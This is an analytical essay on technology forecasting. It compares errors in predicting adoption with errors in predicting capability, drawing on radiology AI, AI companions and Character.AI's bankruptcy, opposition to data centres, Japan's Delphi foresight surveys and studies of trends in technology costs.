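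Hours of use don't measure how much of a task people hand over, but Anthropic's records of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, offer some evidence. The share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27 percent in early 2025 to 39 percent by August. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, 77 percent of uses were mainly automated. The records come from one company whose customers include many programmers, but they suggest that the amount of a task people delegate can grow quickly even without rapid growth in the number of users.

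### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast of what AI would do to a profession predates ChatGPT. In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. That was a capability forecast, and its ten-year deadline passed in autumn 2026. His advice to stop training radiologists also relied on an adoption forecast, that hospitals would soon need far fewer of them.

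On some tasks the capability forecast has come true, or nearly. A Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned half of about 106,000 women having breast-cancer screening to a procedure that used AI. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the images by risk, and only the riskiest got two readers. Screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists did 44 percent less reading. But a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody did.

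The adoption forecast was wrong. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. If the United States had followed Hinton's advice from 2017, it would now have at least 5,000 fewer radiologists during a shortage.

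Hospitals did adopt the technology. By late 2025 American regulators had cleared about a thousand AI products for radiology. But most of them look for one or a few conditions in one type of scan, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. Early systems also generalised poorly across hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that software trained to spot pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, partly because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Testing on a single test set can easily miss this kind of capability problem.

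Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep a person reading scans even when the software is good. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist, whose insurer knows roughly how often that happens. A fault in autonomous software could affect thousands of patients at once. Mousa found that some malpractice policies exclude AI altogether. In the United States, most of these products are cleared only to assist a doctor.

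Payment can also speed or slow adoption. From the early 2000s Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid extra when clinics used an earlier kind of software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. The software spread quickly because of this payment, and by 2012 clinics used it on more than 80 percent of digital mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software to 130,000 read without it and found no improvement in accuracy. Many better products since then have had no payment of their own.

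Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a study of Canadian hospitals, radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time on it and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. If AI halved the reading time and changed nothing else, each scan would take 82 percent as much of a radiologist's time as before, so the same staff could handle 22 percent more scans. If the number of scans grew by 4 percent a year, that spare capacity would be gone in about five years. Faster reading may even increase demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

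Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his capability forecast, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on how much of the job was reading images, who would be liable for mistakes and how many scans doctors would order. He made a capability error about the range of conditions and a permission error about unsupervised use. His largest mistake was to confuse hospitals' adoption of AI with its depth of use.

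### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company, affection or emotional support. Hardly anyone predicted how widely people would use chatbots this way, and estimates of that use still depend on the definition. In 2025 the charity Common Sense Media found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 13 percent used one every day. It counted general chatbots when teenagers used them as companions. When Pew asked about particular products the same year, only 9 percent of teenagers said they used Character.AI, the best-known companion service.

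Regular use is much rarer among adults. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in 2025. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year; 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard classified over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that about 2 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection and less than half a percent were role-play or games. People who want a companion may use a service built for that purpose, so ChatGPT's records probably understate how much people use AI for companionship.

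Stanford HAI reports that 36 percent of Americans were "not excited at all" about AI companionship, the largest share in an international survey in which 52 percent of respondents felt at least some excitement. Only 7 percent of American adults expected AI to have a good effect on personal relationships over the next 20 years. But disapproval was a poor guide to the future of online dating, which internet users were evenly split on in 2005. AI companions may also face less stigma than dating sites did, because people can talk to a chatbot for years without telling anyone. That secrecy makes surveys less reliable and could slow the habit's spread among friends.

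Character.AI shows that a service can attract millions of users and still fail as a business. It let people chat with characters that other users had invented, and in 2025 it reported about 20 million monthly users. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration:

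| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing costs, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | 2.8 |
| Highest revenue from all sources | 5.3 |

Even in its best month, the company earned less than it spent per month on computing alone in its cheapest year. A subscription cost about $10 a month, so subscription revenue at its peak came from roughly 280,000 subscribers, or about 1.4 percent of users. Computing in 2025 cost only about 50 cents a month for each of the 20 million users, but most of them paid nothing, and advertising didn't make up the difference.

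The company also faced lawsuits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes suits by families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and in early 2026 it settled several of the lawsuits. Its bankruptcy announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

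Minors were a smaller part of the service than the publicity suggested. State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Some teenagers lie about their age, and the youngest users may have been among the keenest. Even so, losing a tenth of its accounts would not explain why the company had lost money at every stage.

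Anyone who forecast in 2022 that millions of people would talk to invented characters was right. The investors of 2023 made mainly a cost error, but also a permission error. They made an acceptance error too, because people liked the characters but mostly not enough to pay for them. Koebler calls the bankruptcy one of the first signs of a collapsing AI bubble, but one company with unusually low revenue per user is weak evidence for that. In the December auction, a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The company said the service would keep running.

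### Public opinion and the data-centre votes

Americans were wary of AI before most of them used it. Pew found that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025 while use kept growing. In early 2026, 42 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 17 percent a positive one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

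Opinion on AI in general then barely moved, but opposition to local data centres grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. Opposition rose by the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase.

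The level of opposition is less certain than the rise. Annenberg found 49 percent opposed in March, while a Gallup poll the same month found about 70 percent, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres, and almost everyone who answered took a side. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, and 30 percent chose it. Many of them presumably leaned against data centres but didn't feel strongly.

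On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Piqua and four other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts of power. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the opposition mainly to anger about electricity bills and pollution.

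The votes are better evidence than a poll because they were real decisions, but they overstate how united the country is. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project is planned or opponents are organised, and some of the November measures were only advisory. The votes also show that Gallup's question about the most important problem is a poor guide to politics. In 2025 about six in a thousand Americans named technology, and a year later AI's opponents won 40 of 41 local votes.

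Pollsters disagree about why people oppose data centres. Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First, quoted by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026), said the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general" as well as worries about water and energy. Annenberg's results don't fit his explanation well, because the same people became much more hostile to data centres without becoming more worried about AI. It is still plausible that people who had disliked AI for years found something nearby that they could vote against, which is a weaker version of Wride's claim.

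Heavy users are the best test of whether AI use and hostility to AI can grow together. In Annenberg's summer survey, these were people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| Summer 2026 | Never used AI in the past month | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be bad for the country | 54% | 29% |
| Expect it to be bad for jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Expect it to be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% |
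| Say the government has regulated it too little | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose a data centre in their area | 64% | 60% |

Americans who use AI several times a week are much less gloomy about it overall than people who never use it, but they are about as negative on jobs, privacy and data centres. In the spring, 48 percent of these heavy users opposed a local data centre, and their opposition had grown about as much as everyone else's.

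People can consistently use AI and oppose it. A resident of Piqua who uses a chatbot for help with letters loses nothing by voting against a local data centre, because the chatbot can run on one in another state. Giving up the chatbot would mean losing that help. Similarly, someone may fear that AI will eliminate their job and still use it daily because their colleagues do. In 2026, however, the number of people who told Annenberg they used AI fell while opposition to data centres rose, so the figures don't show use and hostility rising together over the same months.

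This kind of hostility is therefore unlikely to make people abandon chatbots first. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. If enough places follow, companies will have to build in more expensive locations or wait longer for computing power, and users will notice higher prices or tighter limits on free services. A forecaster who looked only at the number of users would probably record this as an error about costs, although it began when governments withheld permits.

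## Track records of large sets of forecasts

People still talk about the videophone and the home robot because those forecasts failed in public. They have forgotten other failed forecasts. In 1977, for example, Japanese experts expected a kind of millimetre-wave radio link to be practical by 1990, but a rival technology overtook it.

This selective memory can distort a comparison between capability and adoption. Suppose forecasters make 500 forecasts of each kind, and 30 percent of each fail. Writers later retell one in five of the failed adoption forecasts, because readers remember the product, but only one in fifty of the failed capability forecasts. Readers will see 30 failed adoption forecasts and three failed capability forecasts, and will conclude that adoption is much harder to predict, although the failure rates were identical. A fairer test scores every forecast in a collection,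 including the dull ones.

### Japan's surveys from 1971 to 1992

The largest such collection comes from the Delphi surveys that Japan's government has run about every five years since 1971. The first survey asked experts about 644 topics, and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Around 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the first five surveys and marked each topic as fully, partially or not realised. Yokoo reports that about 70 percent were fully or partially realised.

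Most of that 70 percent was only partial realization. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2011) gives the realization rates about 20 years after each survey, and the share of topics that predicted widespread use rather than a discovery, a working technology or its first practical use.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised | Topics about widespread use |
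|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 19% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 25% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 26% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 27% |

The falling share of fully realised topics doesn't prove that the experts got worse. Topics they expected relatively soon were more likely to come true, and these made up 24 percent of the 1971 survey but under 2 percent of the 1992 survey.

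"Partially realised" was also a generous category. By the end of 2009, the panels had given that mark to 13 topics from the 1992 survey that experts had not expected until at least 2015. These included an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion and an understanding of ageing good enough to use in anti-ageing therapy. Few biologists in 2009 would have said either problem was nearly solved.

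The panels didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one, so the 70 percent isn't an ordinary hit rate either. They counted a technology that arrived 15 years late as realised and one that wasn't yet due as unrealised.

Some of the dates were badly wrong. In the 1977 survey, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In later surveys the expected date moved to around 2000, then the mid-2000s, then about 2010, and in the ninth survey 2023, so it was always between 13 and 21 years away. The experts were too pessimistic about cloning. In the sixth survey, which they answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Yokoo points out that a median doesn't show the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

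### Why topics failed

For each unrealised topic, the panels recorded one or more reasons: technical difficulty, social problems, cost, low need or the arrival of a rival technology. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health care the panels cited it for more than 75 percent of unrealised topics. Cost mattered most in areas such as energy, transport and space. Social problems and low need were cited more often in the first two surveys, which had more topics with a social side. Technical difficulty made up a growing share of the reasons in later surveys.

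This is evidence against the idea that forecasters usually misjudge users. If they did, low need and social problems should have topped the list.

But the record is tilted towards technical reasons, partly because only about a quarter of the topics were about widespread use. Technologies that never work also can't be counted as failures of demand. Suppose 90 technologies must first work and then attract users, and a third of those that reach each stage fail there. Thirty would fail for technical reasons and 20 of the remaining 60 for lack of demand, even though the two stages were equally hard.

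The third and probably most serious problem is that the panels gave reasons only for topics they marked as not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that topics about widespread use are hard to score and often ended up as "partially realised". If experts expected half of households to adopt something and only a twentieth did, a panel could easily have marked the topic "partially realised" and given no reason for the shortfall.

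The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70 percent had been fully or partially realised. Researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then asked experts about topics they couldn't settle. The set included 147 topics from 1992 that the earlier panels had marked as failures, which should have lowered the figure. However, a vaguely defined topic could count as "partially realised" if it had come true to some extent.

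### Sorting 13 failed forecasts

Yokoo lists 13 unrealised topics from the 100 most important that experts in 1992 had expected to be realised by 2009. They are a useful sample to sort into adoption and capability claims because Yokoo picked them by importance and date, not by why they failed. In the table, a topic is an adoption claim if it specifies widespread use, coverage or a result that depends on widespread use, and a capability claim if it specifies only that something will be developed or put to practical use.

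| Topic | Expected by | Kind of claim | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance coherent optical communication | 1999 | Capability | Technical |
| An organisation to train earth scientists | 2001 | Neither | Social |
| HIV vaccine | 2003 | Capability | Technical |
| Widespread early detection raises five-year cancer survival above 70% | 2003 | Adoption | Technical, social, cost and other |
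| Data storage that writes over 1 gigabyte a second | 2004 | Capability | Technical |
| Chip features under 10 nanometres, made with synchrotron light | 2004 | Capability | Cost and other |
| ISDN, a digital telephone network, reaching almost every country | 2004 | Adoption | Rival technology |
| Instruments that detect parts per trillion | 2004 | Capability | Low need |
| Large amorphous solar cells with over 20% efficiency | 2004 | Capability | Technical |
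| Treatment that prevents cancer from spreading | 2007 | Capability | Technical |
| Extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors | 2008 | Adoption | Technical |
| Disposal of high-level nuclear waste | 2009 | Capability | Social |
| Fast development of large, error-free software | 2009 | Capability | Technical |

Nine of the 13 are capability claims, three are adoption claims and one is neither. Technical difficulty was the only recorded reason for seven of them and one of several reasons for an eighth.

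The kind of claim a forecast makes often differs from the kind of error that makes it fail. Experts predicted the extensive use of room-temperature superconductors, which is an adoption claim, but the error was one of capability because industry had nothing to adopt. The nuclear waste forecast was the reverse. It mentioned only a disposal technology in practical use, but the recorded obstacle was social, most likely that communities didn't want the waste near them. This counts as a permission error in the terms used for the other cases.

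The cancer topic could count as either adoption or capability, because survival depends both on how many people attend screening and on how well doctors can treat what they find. Moving it to capability would leave only two adoption claims in the table.

ISDN shows a different difficulty, which is that a forecast can be right about what people want but wrong about which technology will provide it. ISDN worked, and telephone companies sold it in many countries, but then the internet spread over other kinds of connection. The forecast was an acceptance error about ISDN itself, because people wanted it much less than expected once they had something better, but it was right that people would want digital links to the whole world. Assessors gave a rival technology as a reason for around 30 percent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, most often in electronics and communications.

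Even the recorded reasons for failure are open to argument. Experts in 1987 expected electronic newspapers, delivered to subscribers by broadcast signal, to be in wide use by 2001. The panels attributed the failure of this forecast to low need, but by 2009 millions of people were reading newspapers on the web, so "rival technology" fits at least as well. The panels also cited low need for the failure of a forecast in the 1977 survey that programmers would use voice input by 1996. But speech recognition still made many mistakes in 1996, so programmers had little chance to find out whether they wanted to program by voice.

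Some of the failed capability forecasts were wrong only about timing. Coherent optical communication became standard on long-distance cables in the 2010s, and an ordinary computer drive can now write more than a gigabyte a second.

### Two dates for each technology

Until 2001, the organisers of Japan's science and technology foresight surveys built the stage of development into each topic. Experts might date the practical use of one technology and the widespread use of another, but they didn't date two stages of the same one. This changed in the eighth survey, as described in *Science and Technology Foresight Survey Delphi Analysis* (2005), from the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP). For most of the survey's 858 topics, the institute asked when the technology would first work and when people would be able to use it in products or services.

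The experts expected long waits, from 3.5 years for a video search system that would account for the searcher's interests to 16 years for generating electricity from differences in ocean temperature. In the life sciences, they expected a wait of ten years or more for 70 percent of topics.

One of the longest gaps between the expected dates of technical success and use was for reprogramming ordinary body cells into stem cells. The experts expected it to work around 2015 and to reach use in 2029. Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University did it with mouse cells in 2006, the year after the report came out, and with human cells in 2007. By about 2010 a company was selling heart cells made this way to laboratories. Both dates were far too late if those cells count as a product, but 2029 was much closer if the experts meant treatments for patients.

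The expected gaps had shrunk by the eleventh survey. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) describes a questionnaire on 702 topics, which 5,352 experts answered between February and June 2019. It lists the topics that scored highest for importance and for Japan's competitiveness, and 25 different topics on these lists have forecast dates for both technical and social realization. The gap between the two dates ranges from one to four years and averages exactly two.

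| Topic in the 2019 survey | Technology works | Available in society |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of vehicles and infrastructure against hacking | 2028 | 2029 |
| Farm robots that replace people | 2026 | 2029 |
| Cheap, long-life batteries for electric cars | 2029 | 2032 |
| Treatment for diseases such as Alzheimer's, before symptoms appear | 2032 | 2035 |
| Power semiconductors better than silicon carbide | 2029 | 2033 |

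The average gap in these examples is shorter than the shortest gap among all the topics in 2005. Part of the difference may come from the form of the question. In 2005 the experts chose from ten-year periods for dates after 2015, while in 2019 all the periods were five years long. The longer periods could have inflated the 2005 gaps. Experts may also have come to expect products sooner.

The first date means that the technology works somewhere in the world, according to MEXT, the Japanese science ministry. Two years is very little time for a company to then design a product, make it affordable and get it approved. For a new Alzheimer's treatment, three years would hardly cover the clinical trials, unless the experts counted the trials as part of making the technology work.

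NISTEP defines the second date, "social realisation", as the point at which people can use the technology as a product or service, so despite its name it is a forecast of availability rather than adoption. By that definition, AT&T's Picturephone reached social realisation when it went on sale in 1970, even though it later failed. So even if every date in the 2019 survey turns out right, we won't learn how well experts predict demand.

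The experts expected the law to matter more for bringing a technology into use than for making it work. NISTEP lists the ten topics for which most respondents wanted new legal rules, and in all ten the share was higher for the second stage. For flying cars that carry people in cities, 64 percent wanted new rules for making the technology work and 80 percent for bringing it into use. For voting in all elections over the internet, the figures were 81 and 90 percent.

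Some evidence also suggests that experts are less sure of dates for social use. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared answers to the tenth survey before and after the experts saw everyone else's. The median date changed for about 20 percent of topics, usually to two or three years later. Changes were most common for dates of social use and for dates far in the future. The experts may have been less confident of those answers, or other people's views may have influenced them more. In either case, the revised dates were not necessarily more accurate.

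### The 2025 survey

More than 4,700 experts answered the twelfth survey, according to Koiwai (2026), in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*. Many of its topics are about how people will live. Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査*, list several with their expected dates of social realisation:

- 2036: working arrangements that let people help solve social problems wherever they live and whatever their job
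- 2038: new jobs, more varied ways of working and a halving of average working hours through AI, robots and other technologies
- 2041: a new kind of social security, such as a universal basic income
- 2043: an international agreement on the well-being of multiple species

The 2038 topic combines three claims, which future assessors may well mark as partially realised. Halving working hours in 13 years would require them to fall by about 5 percent a year. In Japan, average hours fell by about a fifth between 1990 and 2023, or 0.7 percent a year. The 2041 and 2043 topics depend mainly on politics, so even a perfect forecast of technology would do little to help predict them.

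In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all the surveys since 1987 for topics that mention AI.

| Year of survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics mentioning AI | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The 2010 survey had no topics that mentioned AI by name, two years before neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition. Some topics may have described AI in other words, but the pattern closely follows the field's booms and slumps. Scoring the 2010 topics could not reveal this omission, because scoring covers only the forecasts that the survey asked for.

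The experts also rated each topic's importance to the country. The lowest-rated AI topic, at 30 out of 100, came from 1987 and described a system to advise families at home, including parents and children. Many people now ask chatbots for that kind of advice. Although the rating wasn't a forecast of demand, it shows that the experts gave little weight to a use the organisers had thought of.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

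In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel score them for a 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had happened in time, but that about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had.

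Albright credited this success to long-running trends in the underlying components. By 1967 electronic parts had been getting smaller and cheaper for years, and forecasters could reasonably expect that to continue. The list also included human hibernation lasting months or years, but forecasters had no comparable trend for it.

Most of the successful forecasts in computing and communications were claims about capability, or could be read that way. The list included direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, cheap home video recording and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", all of which existed by 2000. Kahn and Wiener didn't estimate how many people would own a pocket phone, so they could not have underestimated demand as badly as AT&T did in the 1980s.

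A few items are worded as adoption claims. Business use of computers was clearly "pervasive" by 2000, but it is less clear whether the use of nuclear reactors for power was "widespread." Reactors produced about a sixth of the world's electricity that year, but most countries had none. The forecast could therefore count as correct if "widespread" means a large share of the electricity supply, but not if it means use in most countries.

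Other items combine claims with different outcomes. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers to run the household and communicate with the outside world. By 2000 millions of home computers were connected to the internet, but hardly any ran a household. Kahn and Wiener also listed "automated or more mechanized housekeeping". That forecast was correct only because it said "or", since microwave ovens and dishwashers had made housework more mechanised without any of the robots that people expected in the 1960s.

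### Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers

Ray Kurzweil's predictions scored very differently depending on who assessed them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford University, organised an independent assessment, volunteers judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong.

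Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for that year into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers assess them in 2020. He asked the volunteers to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019, so that changes in behaviour during the pandemic wouldn't count. They judged more than half plainly false.

Several of those predictions were about habits. Kurzweil expected keyboards to be rare by 2019 and people to communicate with computers mainly by speech and gesture. This was an acceptance error, because phones could understand dictation quite well by then but people kept typing, partly because they can do it silently in a shared office. He also expected most roads to have automated driving systems, which was mainly a capability error. Finally, he expected people to begin having relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and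 lovers. A volunteer in 2020 could fairly have called that false or barely true, but it would be much easier to defend now.

The foundation executive Holden Karnofsky commissioned a larger study, which the consultancy Arb Research published in 2022. Arb collected hundreds of predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made outside their fiction. When ambiguous predictions were excluded, Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time. Karnofsky concluded that the track record of such futurists looked "fine".

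Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of many futurists the same year, thought the scoring was too generous because it gave credit to vague predictions and to ones that came true only on a charitable reading. By his stricter standard, Kurzweil's accuracy was below 10%. Luu was more interested in how people made their predictions, and found that those who knew a subject in detail did better than those who applied one big idea to everything.

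Luu's objection is strong, and it affects adoption claims most. In a BBC programme in 1964, Clarke said that in perhaps 50 years a man could run his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. He added that people would no longer commute but communicate. By 2014 the first part was close to true for many office jobs, but most office workers still travelled to work. A scorer who treats this as one prediction about telecommunications will probably mark it as correct, while one who separates the two parts will record an accurate capability forecast and a failed adoption forecast.

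### Method and horizon

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues gathered several hundred forecasts from many sources and looked for features associated with accuracy. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than those based on expert judgement and other qualitative methods, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

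Quantitative methods may have done better partly because they weren't assigned at random and were used more on technologies with long, steady records, which are easier to predict by any method. Adoption forecasters usually have no such record before a product's launch, so they probably can't fix this disadvantage by choosing a better technique.

For a 2018 paper, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and found the predictions quite accurate overall. They were more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Albright's panel had found much the same division in Kahn and Wiener's list.

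Armies, however, are unusual customers because they fund the development of the technology they want, set its specifications and then order soldiers to use it. A forecaster who knows an army's plans knows a good deal about future demand, but consumers don't make plans like these.

None of these studies can show whether adoption is harder to predict than capability. That would require pairs of forecasts by the same people, about the same technology and year, with one predicting capability and the other the number of users. The scored collections contain almost no such pairs. If the capability claims in one list were compared with the adoption claims in another, any difference in accuracy could also come from differences in subject, time horizon or the strictness of the judges.

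The 2019 Japanese survey includes a few topics with numbers that would suit such a test. One is that ordinary people will make at least 30 percent of their everyday payments in a virtual currency outside the control of central banks. The technology for such payments already existed when the experts answered, so if the forecast fails, a missing invention won't be the reason.

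## How the two kinds of error differ across the cases

The table lists the best-documented forecast from each of the six cases, or the nearest thing to one.

| Case and forecast | Direction | Rough size of error | Main kind of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videophones: AT&T's million sets by 1980 | Too high | About 2,000 times | Acceptance and cost | Low |
| Home robots: Cabet's 4 to 5 million by 1990 | Too high | At least 50 times | Capability | High |
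| Online dating: sceptics of the 1990s and early 2000s | Too low | Unknown, since they gave no figures | Acceptance | Medium |
| Virtual reality: Goldman Sachs's 125 million headsets a year by 2025 | Too high | About 18 times | Acceptance, partly because of discomfort | Medium |
| Self-driving cars: General Motors' city service by 2019 | Too early | About 4.5 years in San Francisco | Capability | High |
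| Generative AI: OpenAI employees' bets on ChatGPT's first week | Too low | At least 10 times | Acceptance | High |

Confidence is lowest for the videophone because nobody can cleanly separate dislike of video from the effects of the high price and the tiny network. All six cases are famous, so we can't infer from the table how often each kind of error occurs.

Not all of the errors can be measured in years. General Motors was four and a half years too early, as a competitor did later open a service like the one it had promised. Nobody can say how many years too early Goldman Sachs was, because companies ship about as many headsets now as they did in 2016.

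### Errors of date

When a technology improves at a steady rate, an error in forecasting its performance or price amounts to an error in timing. The price of solar panels fell by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, so panels that cost twice as much as predicted for a given year were about seven years behind the forecast. Transistor prices fell so quickly that the same twofold error would amount to a delay of less than a year and a half.

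In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well such trends hold. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Starting from different points in the past, they calculated each technology's average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

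Their basic model treats each year's change in cost as the average rate plus a random shock. Later years don't undo the shocks, so they accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the rate from n past yearly changes, the expected squared error after h years is proportional to

h + h²/n

The first term comes from the shocks, and the second comes from measuring the rate imperfectly, which matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. For a forecaster with five past changes to work from, the formula gives a typical error after 20 years that is about nine times the error after one year. With 33 past changes, it is less than six times. These are errors in the logarithm of the cost, so they reflect the ratio of the forecast cost to the actual cost.

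The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula matched the errors closely over the whole 20 years. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically, but their forecast errors were no larger when measured in years. The relationship Farmer and Lafond report implies that, for technologies improving by 10 to 50 percent a year, a typical surprise in a single year moves the schedule forward or back by about ten months to a year.

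Forecasts of solar prices still have wide ranges. In 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, before inflation, with a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5 percent. A planner can work with a range like that because thousands of past forecasts show roughly how often the price should fall outside it, whereas nobody had a comparable record for pre-launch forecasts of headset sales.

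The test makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to exclude 13 without a clear downward trend, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested whether market data could improve on capability forecasts made from past trends. Using 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues, they tracked 204 capabilities, such as the speed of memory chips, and tried to predict the years in which the best performance on sale would jump by about 26 percent or more. One model used four measures of how the best performance had changed so far. Another added 20 indicators of the wider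 market, such as the number of products and manufacturers' shares of them.

The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how well it ranked capabilities that were about to jump above those that weren't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell by 0.042 on average and was lower in 15 of 19 test years. The larger model was also overconfident. Jumps that it gave a 20 to 30 percent chance happened only 11 percent of the time.

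A forecaster who ignored the catalogues would have been no less accurate. This may be partly because the models had as few as 55 past examples to learn from for the earliest test years, and a model with 24 inputs can easily find patterns in 55 examples that don't last. The catalogues also contained no sales figures, so better information about demand might still help.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that improvement came in bursts. Among 29 capabilities they examined closely, 78 percent of the bursts lasted a single year. These bursts are compatible with Farmer and Lafond's fairly steady trends, because a forecaster can know the average rate over a decade without knowing which year will bring the next jump.

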